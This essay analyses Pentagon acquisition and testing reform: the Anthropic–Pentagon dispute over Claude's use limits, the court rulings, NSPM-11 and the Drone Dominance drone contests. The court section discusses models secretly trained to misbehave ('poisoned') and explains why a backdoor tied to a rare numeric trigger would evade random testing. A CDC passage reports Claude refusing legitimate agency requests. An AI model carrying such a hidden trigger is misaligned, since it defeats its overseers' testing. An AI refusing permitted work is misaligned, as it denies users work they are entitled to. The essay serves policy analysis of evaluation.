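Industry argues that the rules were written for a few giant contractors and deter everyone else. A software company that wants to sell to the Pentagon under a traditional contract may have to build a special accounting system and work out what its staff training and software development cost for each product. Mistakes can lead to audits and lawsuits. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*, a law firm's article, called the new exemptions a potential "game-changer" for companies with venture capital because they reduce the legal risk from "accounting technicalities." AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform* quotes the House committee's view that the purchasing system is "too slow, rigid and bureaucratic."

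Toh and Gledhill reply that companies track most of these costs anyway, and that the government will reimburse what they spend on compliance. Large companies probably do track most of them. But reimbursement doesn't help a start-up much, since it has to build the accounting system before it has a contract that could pay for it.

They have a stronger answer on delay. A 2022 GAO study found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts didn't require certified cost data, so this rule can't be slowing most of them. Contractors who are slow to hand over the data also cause some of the delay. But a higher threshold would also do limited harm, because most contracts never had the protection it would remove.

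Critics can show that companies exploit thresholds. Between 2017 and mid-2019, the spare parts supplier TransDigm arranged for 95% of its military contracts to fall below the limit, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that it made $20.8 million in excess profit. Another audit found that Boeing had charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. These cases involve overcharging for simple parts and don't show that anyone sold a weapon that failed.

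The new firms may also gain less than the reformers hope. Spending through other transaction agreements, which Congress created partly to attract outsiders, grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, but Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money went to the largest established contractors. The act may have a similar effect on contracts awarded without competition, since officials are most likely to give these to companies they already know. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* reports that the act raised one approval limit for such contracts from $10 million to $100 million, which presumably lets lower-ranking officials approve bigger ones.

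On testing, the critics' best example is the Army's flexible agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented reality goggles that would show soldiers information about the battlefield. Four years in, the inspector general found that officials still hadn't defined how acceptable the goggles had to be to the soldiers wearing them. A congressman later revealed that most soldiers in a trial had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army spent about $1.5 billion without getting an effective prototype, and in 2025 it put Anduril in charge. The trial did find the problem, but without a minimum standard set in advance, bad results didn't force anyone to stop the program. Toh and Gledhill feared that the Senate's flexible test pathway would make this more common.

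In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit began asking AI suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they evaluated their systems and prevented tampering. Its review a year later found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. A pathway that accepts more of a company's own test results would need more people who can check them, but Hegseth had removed many of those people from their jobs seven months before the act became law.

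## Commercial AI models and the Anthropic dispute

Companies that sell weapons usually have a reason to describe them as readier than they are. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model, Claude, was not ready to run fully autonomous weapons, and refused to allow that use. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Claude is a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own.

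### Four contracts for prototypes

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting." They also promised to brief officials on how their models performed and to forecast the risks of future ones.

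Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had included little evidence and focused on speculative dangers. But a company usually knows before anyone else what its next model will be able to do, so its forecast can help outside testers decide where to look, as long as the company doesn't do the testing itself.

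The Pentagon and outside cloud companies do at least some of the testing of Claude, according to a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Before approving a new version, they give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarizes the declaration. This is the supplier's account, but the government didn't rebut it and relied on part of it in its own argument.

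The contracts also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases." These datasets help a company adapt its model to military work, but a good score on a benchmark the company has already seen is weak evidence that the model will do that work well. The account of the contracts doesn't mention the hidden test data that the Pentagon's 2024 manual calls for.

The Pentagon's AI office, which awarded Anthropic's contract, would be a natural place to keep such data, but both it and the operational test office have lost staff.

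### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance while the limits were in force.

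In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every contract for AI services. Liang took the order to imply that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

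Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

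Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. (The government later conceded that no law allowed him to give contractors that order.)

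Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. Anthropic received its letter of designation the same day.

### What each side said

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that autonomous warfare was among the uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." In an email, he said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. On surveillance, he argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address."

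Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

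The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control beyond its usage policy. But Michael reasonably objected to the phone call, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company's lawyers. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that sided with the government, makes a similar point about the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

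The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement." But the Pentagon can count a commander's decision to launch as human judgment, so Parnell's denial may not have covered everything Anthropic prohibited.

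### A question for testers and a question for governments

The same California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* opens with Anthropic's claim that Claude isn't ready for these uses and the Pentagon's reply that a private company shouldn't decide what is safe, and both could be right.

Tests could largely settle the first claim for a particular weapon. If engineers used Claude to decide which vehicles a drone attacks, testers could put the complete drone through realistic trials, using scenes Anthropic had never seen, and measure how often it attacked the wrong vehicle. They could then compare that with the record of soldiers doing the same job. If the drone did better than the soldiers, even under jamming and deception, Anthropic's objection would be much weaker.

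Tests can't determine what error rate is acceptable, so somebody would still have to choose one. The Pentagon has the stronger claim to make this choice, because its leaders answer to elected officials and its troops bear the consequences of lacking a weapon as well as of having a bad one. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But a company can decline to sell something, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

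Anthropic could have warned that it had not validated Claude for autonomous weapons and left testing and responsibility to the Pentagon. It went further and prohibited that use, and the prohibition would have stayed in force even after a good test until Anthropic agreed to lift it. The court's account of the negotiations mentions no test result that would have ended the prohibition. With only a warning, however, Anthropic would have relied on the Pentagon to test thoroughly, and the Pentagon had just cut its independent test office.

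Permitting "any lawful use" doesn't ensure reliability either, because a weapon can be lawful in some conditions and still fail too often to be worth using. The dispute over surveillance was mostly about what the law should allow, so even perfect test results would not have resolved it.

### Two courts, two answers

The government relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

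| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Emergency request | Blocked the government's actions on March 26 | Refused to block the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |

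In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract, and judged Anthropic a threat. He also has a vote in the first senior review of autonomous weapons.

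Michael's four-page assessment warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon deployed them, the government dropped that argument and said instead that a future version could arrive "poisoned," meaning that Anthropic had secretly trained it to misbehave. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and had offered no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage.

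That was a fair answer to the evidence the government presented, but tests probably protect less against sabotage than it suggests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. A million tests, each with a random ten-digit number, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. The same danger exists with any supplier, though, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

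The Washington court gave that distrust more weight. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Their concern also supports Anthropic's argument about weapons, since a model too unpredictable to trust with office work would be no safer in a drone.

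In September, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes their reasoning that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

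Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court, which had not yet acted, would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its information systems, for both its own use and its contractors' use. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon.

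### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic's refusal put far more money at risk than the contract's maximum value of $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," and over 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. Amodei publicly refused two days after Hegseth threatened the designation, so he knew at least part of the risk.

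The refusal could still have served the company's interests. Anthropic markets itself as a safety-minded developer, and it might have lost customers and employees if it had abandoned its limits. A massacre by a drone running Claude would have damaged its reputation even more. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had already suspended the bans.

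Anthropic's competitors benefited almost immediately. OpenAI reportedly completed a deal for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed." Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements.

OpenAI says its contract also prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If so, either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic, or the wording differs in a way that matters. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. A section of the contract titled "System Oversight" might help settle the question, but it is entirely blacked out in The Intercept's copy. The outlet found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, though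 it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

Two other documents contained a Pentagon request that OpenAI minimize how often its model refused military instructions. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such term. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.)

A group of employees at rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, acting in their personal capacities. Several technology trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment, also filed in support.

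Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In the Air Force's uncrewed fighter program, the threat of replacement gives software companies a reason to find faults in their own products. With general-purpose models, the same threat could discourage companies from disclosing limits if the buyer replaces any company that does. The Pentagon could reply that it objected to Anthropic's contract terms and public campaign, not to the technical warning, but that distinction may not reassure a company deciding what to disclose.

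### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test for a weapon

A drone's specification might require it to recognize 95% of armored vehicles. Claude has no comparable military specification, because Anthropic built it for many tasks, from writing code to summarizing reports. The phrase "any lawful use" adds no requirement that a tester could check. Testers must first choose a use, and good results in one use may reveal little about performance in another.

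The company also holds the training data. If testers ask the model to identify vehicles in published photographs, only the company can readily check whether the model was trained on them. Anthropic, in turn, can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The Intercept notes that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Unless the Pentagon reports failures to the company, the people best able to diagnose them may never hear about them.

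New versions also arrive every few months. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one completely. This makes it hard to argue that only a small part has changed and that most of the old test record still applies. Repeating the 299 clean flights from the earlier drone example for three new versions a year would cost about $90 million annually. Tests that use only prompts cost far less, so testers will be tempted to rely on them.

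But prompts alone can't show how the weapon will perform, because that also depends on the rest of the system, including the model's instructions, the quality of the camera and the software that checks the model's answers. Suppose the model must complete ten steps to find and attack a target, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, it will get all ten right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A good checking program could raise that figure, and a bad camera could lower it, even if the model stayed the same.

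In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, while defense and intelligence agencies had a specially adapted one. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, but the case shows that a test of one version could mislead users of another.

A language model's mistakes may kill people even if the model isn't inside a drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in March, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification" in the war with Iran. If a person approves each target, Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare probably doesn't apply, and neither does senior review. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had the final say, and they trusted a wrong classification. A useful test would therefore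 have the officers who approve targets work at wartime speed, with wrong suggestions mixed in with the right ones.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On June 5, 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that also ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

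Some of these conditions are sensible. An army shouldn't depend on a weapon that its supplier can switch off, and control over changes lets testers examine a new version before troops use it. The same control could delay an urgent repair if officials are slow to approve it. According to the evidence in Lin's court, Claude already met most of these conditions because Anthropic couldn't access deployed models.

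The meaning of "prevent use" is less clear. A narrow reading covers only technical controls such as a remote off switch. A broader one could also include a contract that prohibits autonomous warfare or a model trained to refuse certain requests. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, takes the broader view and describes the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't say this outright, but it orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies.

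Agencies can terminate these contracts for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience ends a contract without blaming the company, and the government normally pays for work already done. In a termination for default, the government declares that the company failed to perform, which can leave the company owing money and make later contracts harder to win. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements," so the Pentagon could keep testing a model it had otherwise excluded. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

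Since the policies also call for reliable and robust AI, agencies could in principle use the termination clause against a supplier whose models kept failing tests. But a supplier that fears termination may hesitate to admit that its model is unfit for some use. Contracts could reduce that fear by stating that reporting a limitation doesn't count as preventing use.

The memorandum requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but it assigns these duties to government agencies rather than suppliers. It sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate, and its policies include making the most advanced models available "without delay." It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to send standard test methods to the White House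 for review. The public may never see those methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate."

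## Buying drones by contest, and the case for speed

The Pentagon uses test results to choose which companies get orders for small attack drones, whereas it bought general-purpose AI models without a specification that testers could check. Under its Drone Dominance program, troops fly rival companies' drones in contests called Gauntlets, and the companies that score best win orders at prices the Pentagon has fixed in advance. Most entries are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using an onboard camera and crashes into the target. The Pentagon intends to buy more than 200,000 drones through the program by 2027.

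### The two Gauntlets

The first Gauntlet began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. About 100 soldiers, marines and special operations troops had two hours to learn each drone, according to DroneXL (2026). They then attacked fixed targets up to 6.6 miles away in the open and up to 1.2 miles away in a built-up area. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that a score out of 100 combined the results of these two missions with the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones each company could produce.

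Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points, almost 12 ahead of the American start-up Neros. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) explains that its pilots steered their drones through a fiber-optic cable, which counters jamming. DroneXL asked whether the near-perfect score reflected flawless flying or scoring that favored ease of use. Flying seems the better explanation, since DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that Skycutter came first in long-distance strikes and second in urban ones, but only third in the operators' evaluation.

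The second Gauntlet was harder to enter. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifier in Michigan, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Nineteen companies qualified, Inside Unmanned Systems reported in *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. Each then had to deliver 120 drones on time or lose its place and its payment.

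| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Companies | About 25 | 19 |
| Flights | Roughly 800 | 1,858 |
| Training for the pilots | Two hours per drone | About three days, as planned |
| Targets | Fixed | Fixed and moving, as planned |
| Companies winning orders | 11 | 9, in two categories |
| Drones to be bought | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

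Perennial Autonomy came first in long-range strikes, followed by Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters category, ahead of ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who pointed to rapid progress. All 11 long-range designs reached 15 kilometers, while only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10.

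That comparison overstates the improvement in the second round. In the first, every drone, including those built to fly through buildings, had to attempt both missions. In the second, companies chose their mission, and a long-range drone had to fly 10 kilometers at the qualifier to stay in the competition. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the rule changes alone would have raised the figure.

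### What a place is worth

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Navy contracting channel, sets out the Pentagon's terms for the second round. The Pentagon pays $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,250 for a munition, and at least 60% of the drones must come with a munition. At that minimum, the average is 4,500 + 0.6 × 3,250 = $6,450 per drone. The plan gave first place an order for 8,000 drones and each lower place 1,000 fewer, down to 4,000 for fifth. Moving up one place among the winners is therefore worth about $6.5m in sales, and moving from sixth to fifth is worth about $26m.

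The actual orders fit this plan. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports orders for 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros, the quantities that a first-place and a third-place finish would earn.

This is a better incentive than the Army gave Ford with the Sergeant York. A company can't get a large order until ordinary troops have flown its drone, and it can rank higher by finding and fixing faults beforehand. That gives it good reason to pay for private tests, even if it doesn't care what happens to the drone later.

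A company's incentives change once it wins an order, because it then has five months to deliver. If it takes between five and eight months, the Pentagon cuts the payment by 20%, which would cost a fifth-place company about $5.2m if its whole order were late. After eight months the Pentagon may cancel the rest of the order. If the company finds a weak solder joint in month four, fixing it can no longer improve the company's rank and may make it miss the deadline. The company still has a reason to fix the fault, because there are later rounds and the Pentagon may give it a production contract without another competition. But the published terms explicitly tie future awards to late or canceled deliveries and have no comparable provision for faults that appear in the field.

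Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reported in August that the first round's winners were having trouble getting parts. A company short of motors may have to use different ones to meet its deadline. The second round also barred Chinese motors and batteries, so some companies had to redesign their drones between rounds. A drone with a new motor and battery isn't quite the one the soldiers flew, and the terms don't mention repeating the contest with drones from the delivered batches.

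Fixed prices add to the problem because the company keeps whatever it saves. The contest protects the Pentagon against cost-cutting that makes a drone miss its target in Colorado, but much less against a cheaper connector that corrodes after a year in a shipping container.

### Tuning for the contest

A company can also focus on what earns points. If the targets are fixed and in the open, it can tune its camera and software for such targets. The Pentagon tried to limit this in the second round by keeping the full scenarios and scoring formula secret, and by warning companies not to expect contact with the pilots during the missions. Hidden scenarios serve the same purpose as the hidden data that the Pentagon's manual requires for testing AI.

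The secrecy makes it harder for losing companies to build better drones for the next round, though such improvement is one of the main reasons to hold several rounds. The companies get no debriefing, so a firm that came sixth may not know whether it lost the order because of jamming, a clumsy controller or its factory.

The program's officials said the first leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry," and the second round's results support that caution. Skycutter fell from first to fourth in long-range strikes and didn't place in close quarters. XTEND, Vector and Swarm won orders after winning nothing in the first round. They may have built better drones, or the new tasks may have suited them.

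Luck probably affected the scores too. The first round had roughly 800 flights, or about 32 per company. If a drone hits its target 70% of the time in the long run, its hit rate over 32 flights would typically be off by about 8 percentage points through chance alone. Six of the 11 winners scored within three points of one another. The score wasn't simply a hit rate, but those six could easily have finished in a different order, and the last winner and the first loser might have swapped places. The second round had about 81 flights per design, which reduces the typical error to about 5 points.

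### What the contests measured

In March, DroneXL described GPS denial and jammed communications as future additions, so the first round apparently included little of either. The second round's terms called performance under such conditions "paramount," and Perennial says its drones flew in "heavily contested conditions." The leaderboard gives only ranks, so a buyer can't tell how many of each company's drones got through the jamming.

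Safety got less attention than accuracy. Live warheads were optional in the first round, and the companies' own pilots flew the drones that carried them. In the second round, each company had to fit an arming device and deliver ten live warheads, which needed either approval from a joint weapons safety review or a waiver. Ten successes would prove little about reliability, so the safety review has to provide most of the evidence, and a waiver may leave a large gap in that evidence.

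Neither contest could measure reliability over time, because the drones were new and each event lasted only weeks. But companies in the second round have to supply spares for the parts most likely to fail, so the Pentagon can learn which parts the companies expect to fail.

Target recognition was mainly the job of the pilots, who had to identify and track vehicles and command posts before attacking them. Automatic recognition was optional, though it might improve a drone's score. The published plan doesn't mention civilians or any separate count of false identifications. A drone whose software sometimes mistook a tractor for a tank could have done well if its pilot ignored the software's mistakes.

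The contest's terms similarly listed "autonomous behaviors" among the features of particular interest, including software that continues the mission after the radio link breaks. This rewards a company for moving toward the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Neros says its drone flies itself to a target the operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous. Perennial advertised "precise, autonomous engagement," which doesn't specify whether the operator or the drone picks the target. If the drone does, it needs senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies. The terms required munition safety approval but did not mention senior review.

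The government did hold the results. Its Test Resource Management Center was to run the Gauntlets, and officials may use the companies' technical data within the government, though with a few exceptions they can't pass it on. The operational test office has no role in the published plan. At $1.1 billion, the program is well below that office's automatic threshold for purchases. (The orders are formally for prototypes. If they counted as development, the program would exceed the lower threshold that applies there.)

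### Why delay can kill

The best argument for speed comes from Ukraine. Before 2022, its military took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives these figures in his August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise.

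At the midpoints of those ranges, 750 of every 1,000 drones get through instead of 150. If an army spends an extra year approving the new navigation, 600 fewer drones get through for every 1,000 it launches in the meantime, and some of its soldiers die because those attacks failed. Test reports won't list these deaths, and the delay that caused them usually isn't investigated, as a fault that killed a soldier would be.

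Even six months between Gauntlets may be too slow by this standard. At a Senate hearing in March, Senator Jeanne Shaheen said Ukrainian manufacturers had told her they changed their drones every two weeks. Travis Metz, who runs Drone Dominance, has called the first round's pace "insanely slow" to commercial entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

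The Pentagon has sometimes fielded drones quickly. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, and American forces used it in combat on February 28, 2026. Years of testing don't guarantee that the military will want to keep a weapon. The Navy ordered a version of its Fire Scout helicopter drone in 2012. It flew a year later but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and the Navy was phasing it out by 2024.

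But hurrying can also waste time. Lockheed's THAAD missile defense system began testing in 1995 and failed for years. Lockheed told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control caused the failures. The first unit entered service in 2008.

Steckler lists testing as one of eight bottlenecks, along with technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, integration into units and the time people take to make decisions. If he's right, the Pentagon would still be waiting for drones even if it abolished testing. The winners of the first Gauntlet, for example, ran short of parts after they had passed their test.

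### Whether Americans would stop using a bad drone

A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit didn't worry about technology failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap, there are plenty of others, and the pilot sees the failure himself.

The American military has been bad at stopping programs that don't work. Steckler served in a squadron that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones, which were too slow to launch and too sensitive to weather to keep up. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing for more than a decade, until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good way to pass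 on bad news.

The Pentagon can't expect Ukraine's results just by copying its two-week timeline. It would also need a way for a sergeant to report that a drone doesn't work, and someone with the authority to stop the next delivery. Even then, soldiers in a peacetime army may take years to find out what a Ukrainian pilot learns in a week.

### Which checks can be shorter

A rough rule helps to separate the cases. Suppose a check takes w weeks, each week of delay costs d, and there is a chance q that the check finds a fault which would otherwise do harm L before users notice and stop. The check is worth waiting for if

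qL > wd.

For a cheap drone with a human pilot, L is often small. Suppose a fault makes 100 drones at $4,500 each miss before units stop using them, a loss of $450,000. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, a four-week check isn't worth waiting for when each week of delay costs more than $11,250. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to soldiers who were counting on those drones. Still, for faults of this kind, a short contest followed by honest reports from units is probably enough. The same goes for most software updates that affect only steering or video.

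Warheads need safety testing before soldiers use them, even on the cheapest drone, because the first failure of an arming device can kill the soldier carrying it. The Pentagon can save time by vetting one warhead thoroughly and letting many companies use it, as Drone Dominance is partly trying to do with a list of preferred munitions. It would still have to check how each drone connects to the warhead.

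Frequent tests against jamming matter more than long ones, because the enemy changes its methods every few weeks. For the third Gauntlet, the Pentagon plans a semi-permanent test site with GPS jamming and other defenses that companies can't easily reproduce. If companies can use the site before the contest as well as during it, it may improve the drones more than the contest will.

For a weapon that chooses its own targets, L can be enormous. Such a weapon may attack a bus while nobody is watching, and its owners may record the attack as a success. Users won't abandon a weapon over a fault they never see. The most important checks are therefore the ones the Gauntlets left out or made optional: how often the software mistakes civilians for targets, how this changes with the surroundings, and what the weapon does after it loses contact. Steckler similarly thinks Ukraine's approach suits low-cost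 drones with human operators, and points out that fully autonomous ones haven't spread because people still outperform them. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

These longer checks needn't take years. The second Gauntlet took only weeks, and its 1,858 flights would have been enough to give six designs the 299 trials each that the zero-failure rule requires for a 1% failure rate. With drones this cheap, the Pentagon could save time by hiring more testers and building more ranges instead of accepting less evidence. Steckler recommends investing in test environments and in teams that play the enemy, and wants to modernize testing rather than eliminate it.

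The Pentagon has put more effort into removing requirements. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that aren't set by law. An article in War on the Rocks argues that removing such barriers is overdue but insufficient, and that the department now has to build the capacity to evaluate what it deploys.

### Delay as a recorded risk

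In a memorandum of September 28, 2026, Hegseth applied the argument for speed to weapons that shoot drones down, telling reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. The memorandum covers defenses for bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States, where drones have repeatedly appeared without permission. In a revised version dated November 5, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

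Reviewers, like testers, can expect more blame for a missed fault than for a late weapon. Writing down the delay helps correct that imbalance by making the harm it does visible. Some of the other changes look sensible too. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each service needn't start from nothing. Approval to run software on military networks is supposed to take days or weeks instead of months, but Vincent reports that this applies to systems that have already been tested and validated.

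The problem is that denials and delays both count as inaction. An official who refuses an interceptor because it might fall on a highway has to report himself, just like one who forgot to review the request. Vincent's accounts mention no similar record of faults discovered after a quick approval. An official who wants a clean record therefore has an incentive to approve early, even if he is unsure the interceptor is safe.

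The task force that receives these reports also wants and buys the weapons. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon used it to award a $500 million contract to Perennial, the winner of the long-range Gauntlet. Under the November version, completed legal reviews still reach the Pentagon's general counsel, but they go through the task force's own legal adviser. This may change only the route they take. An easy improvement would be to make the task force publish, at least within the Pentagon, a list of the harm each delay caused and a list of what went wrong with each weapon it hurried.

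### Who would test for the new command

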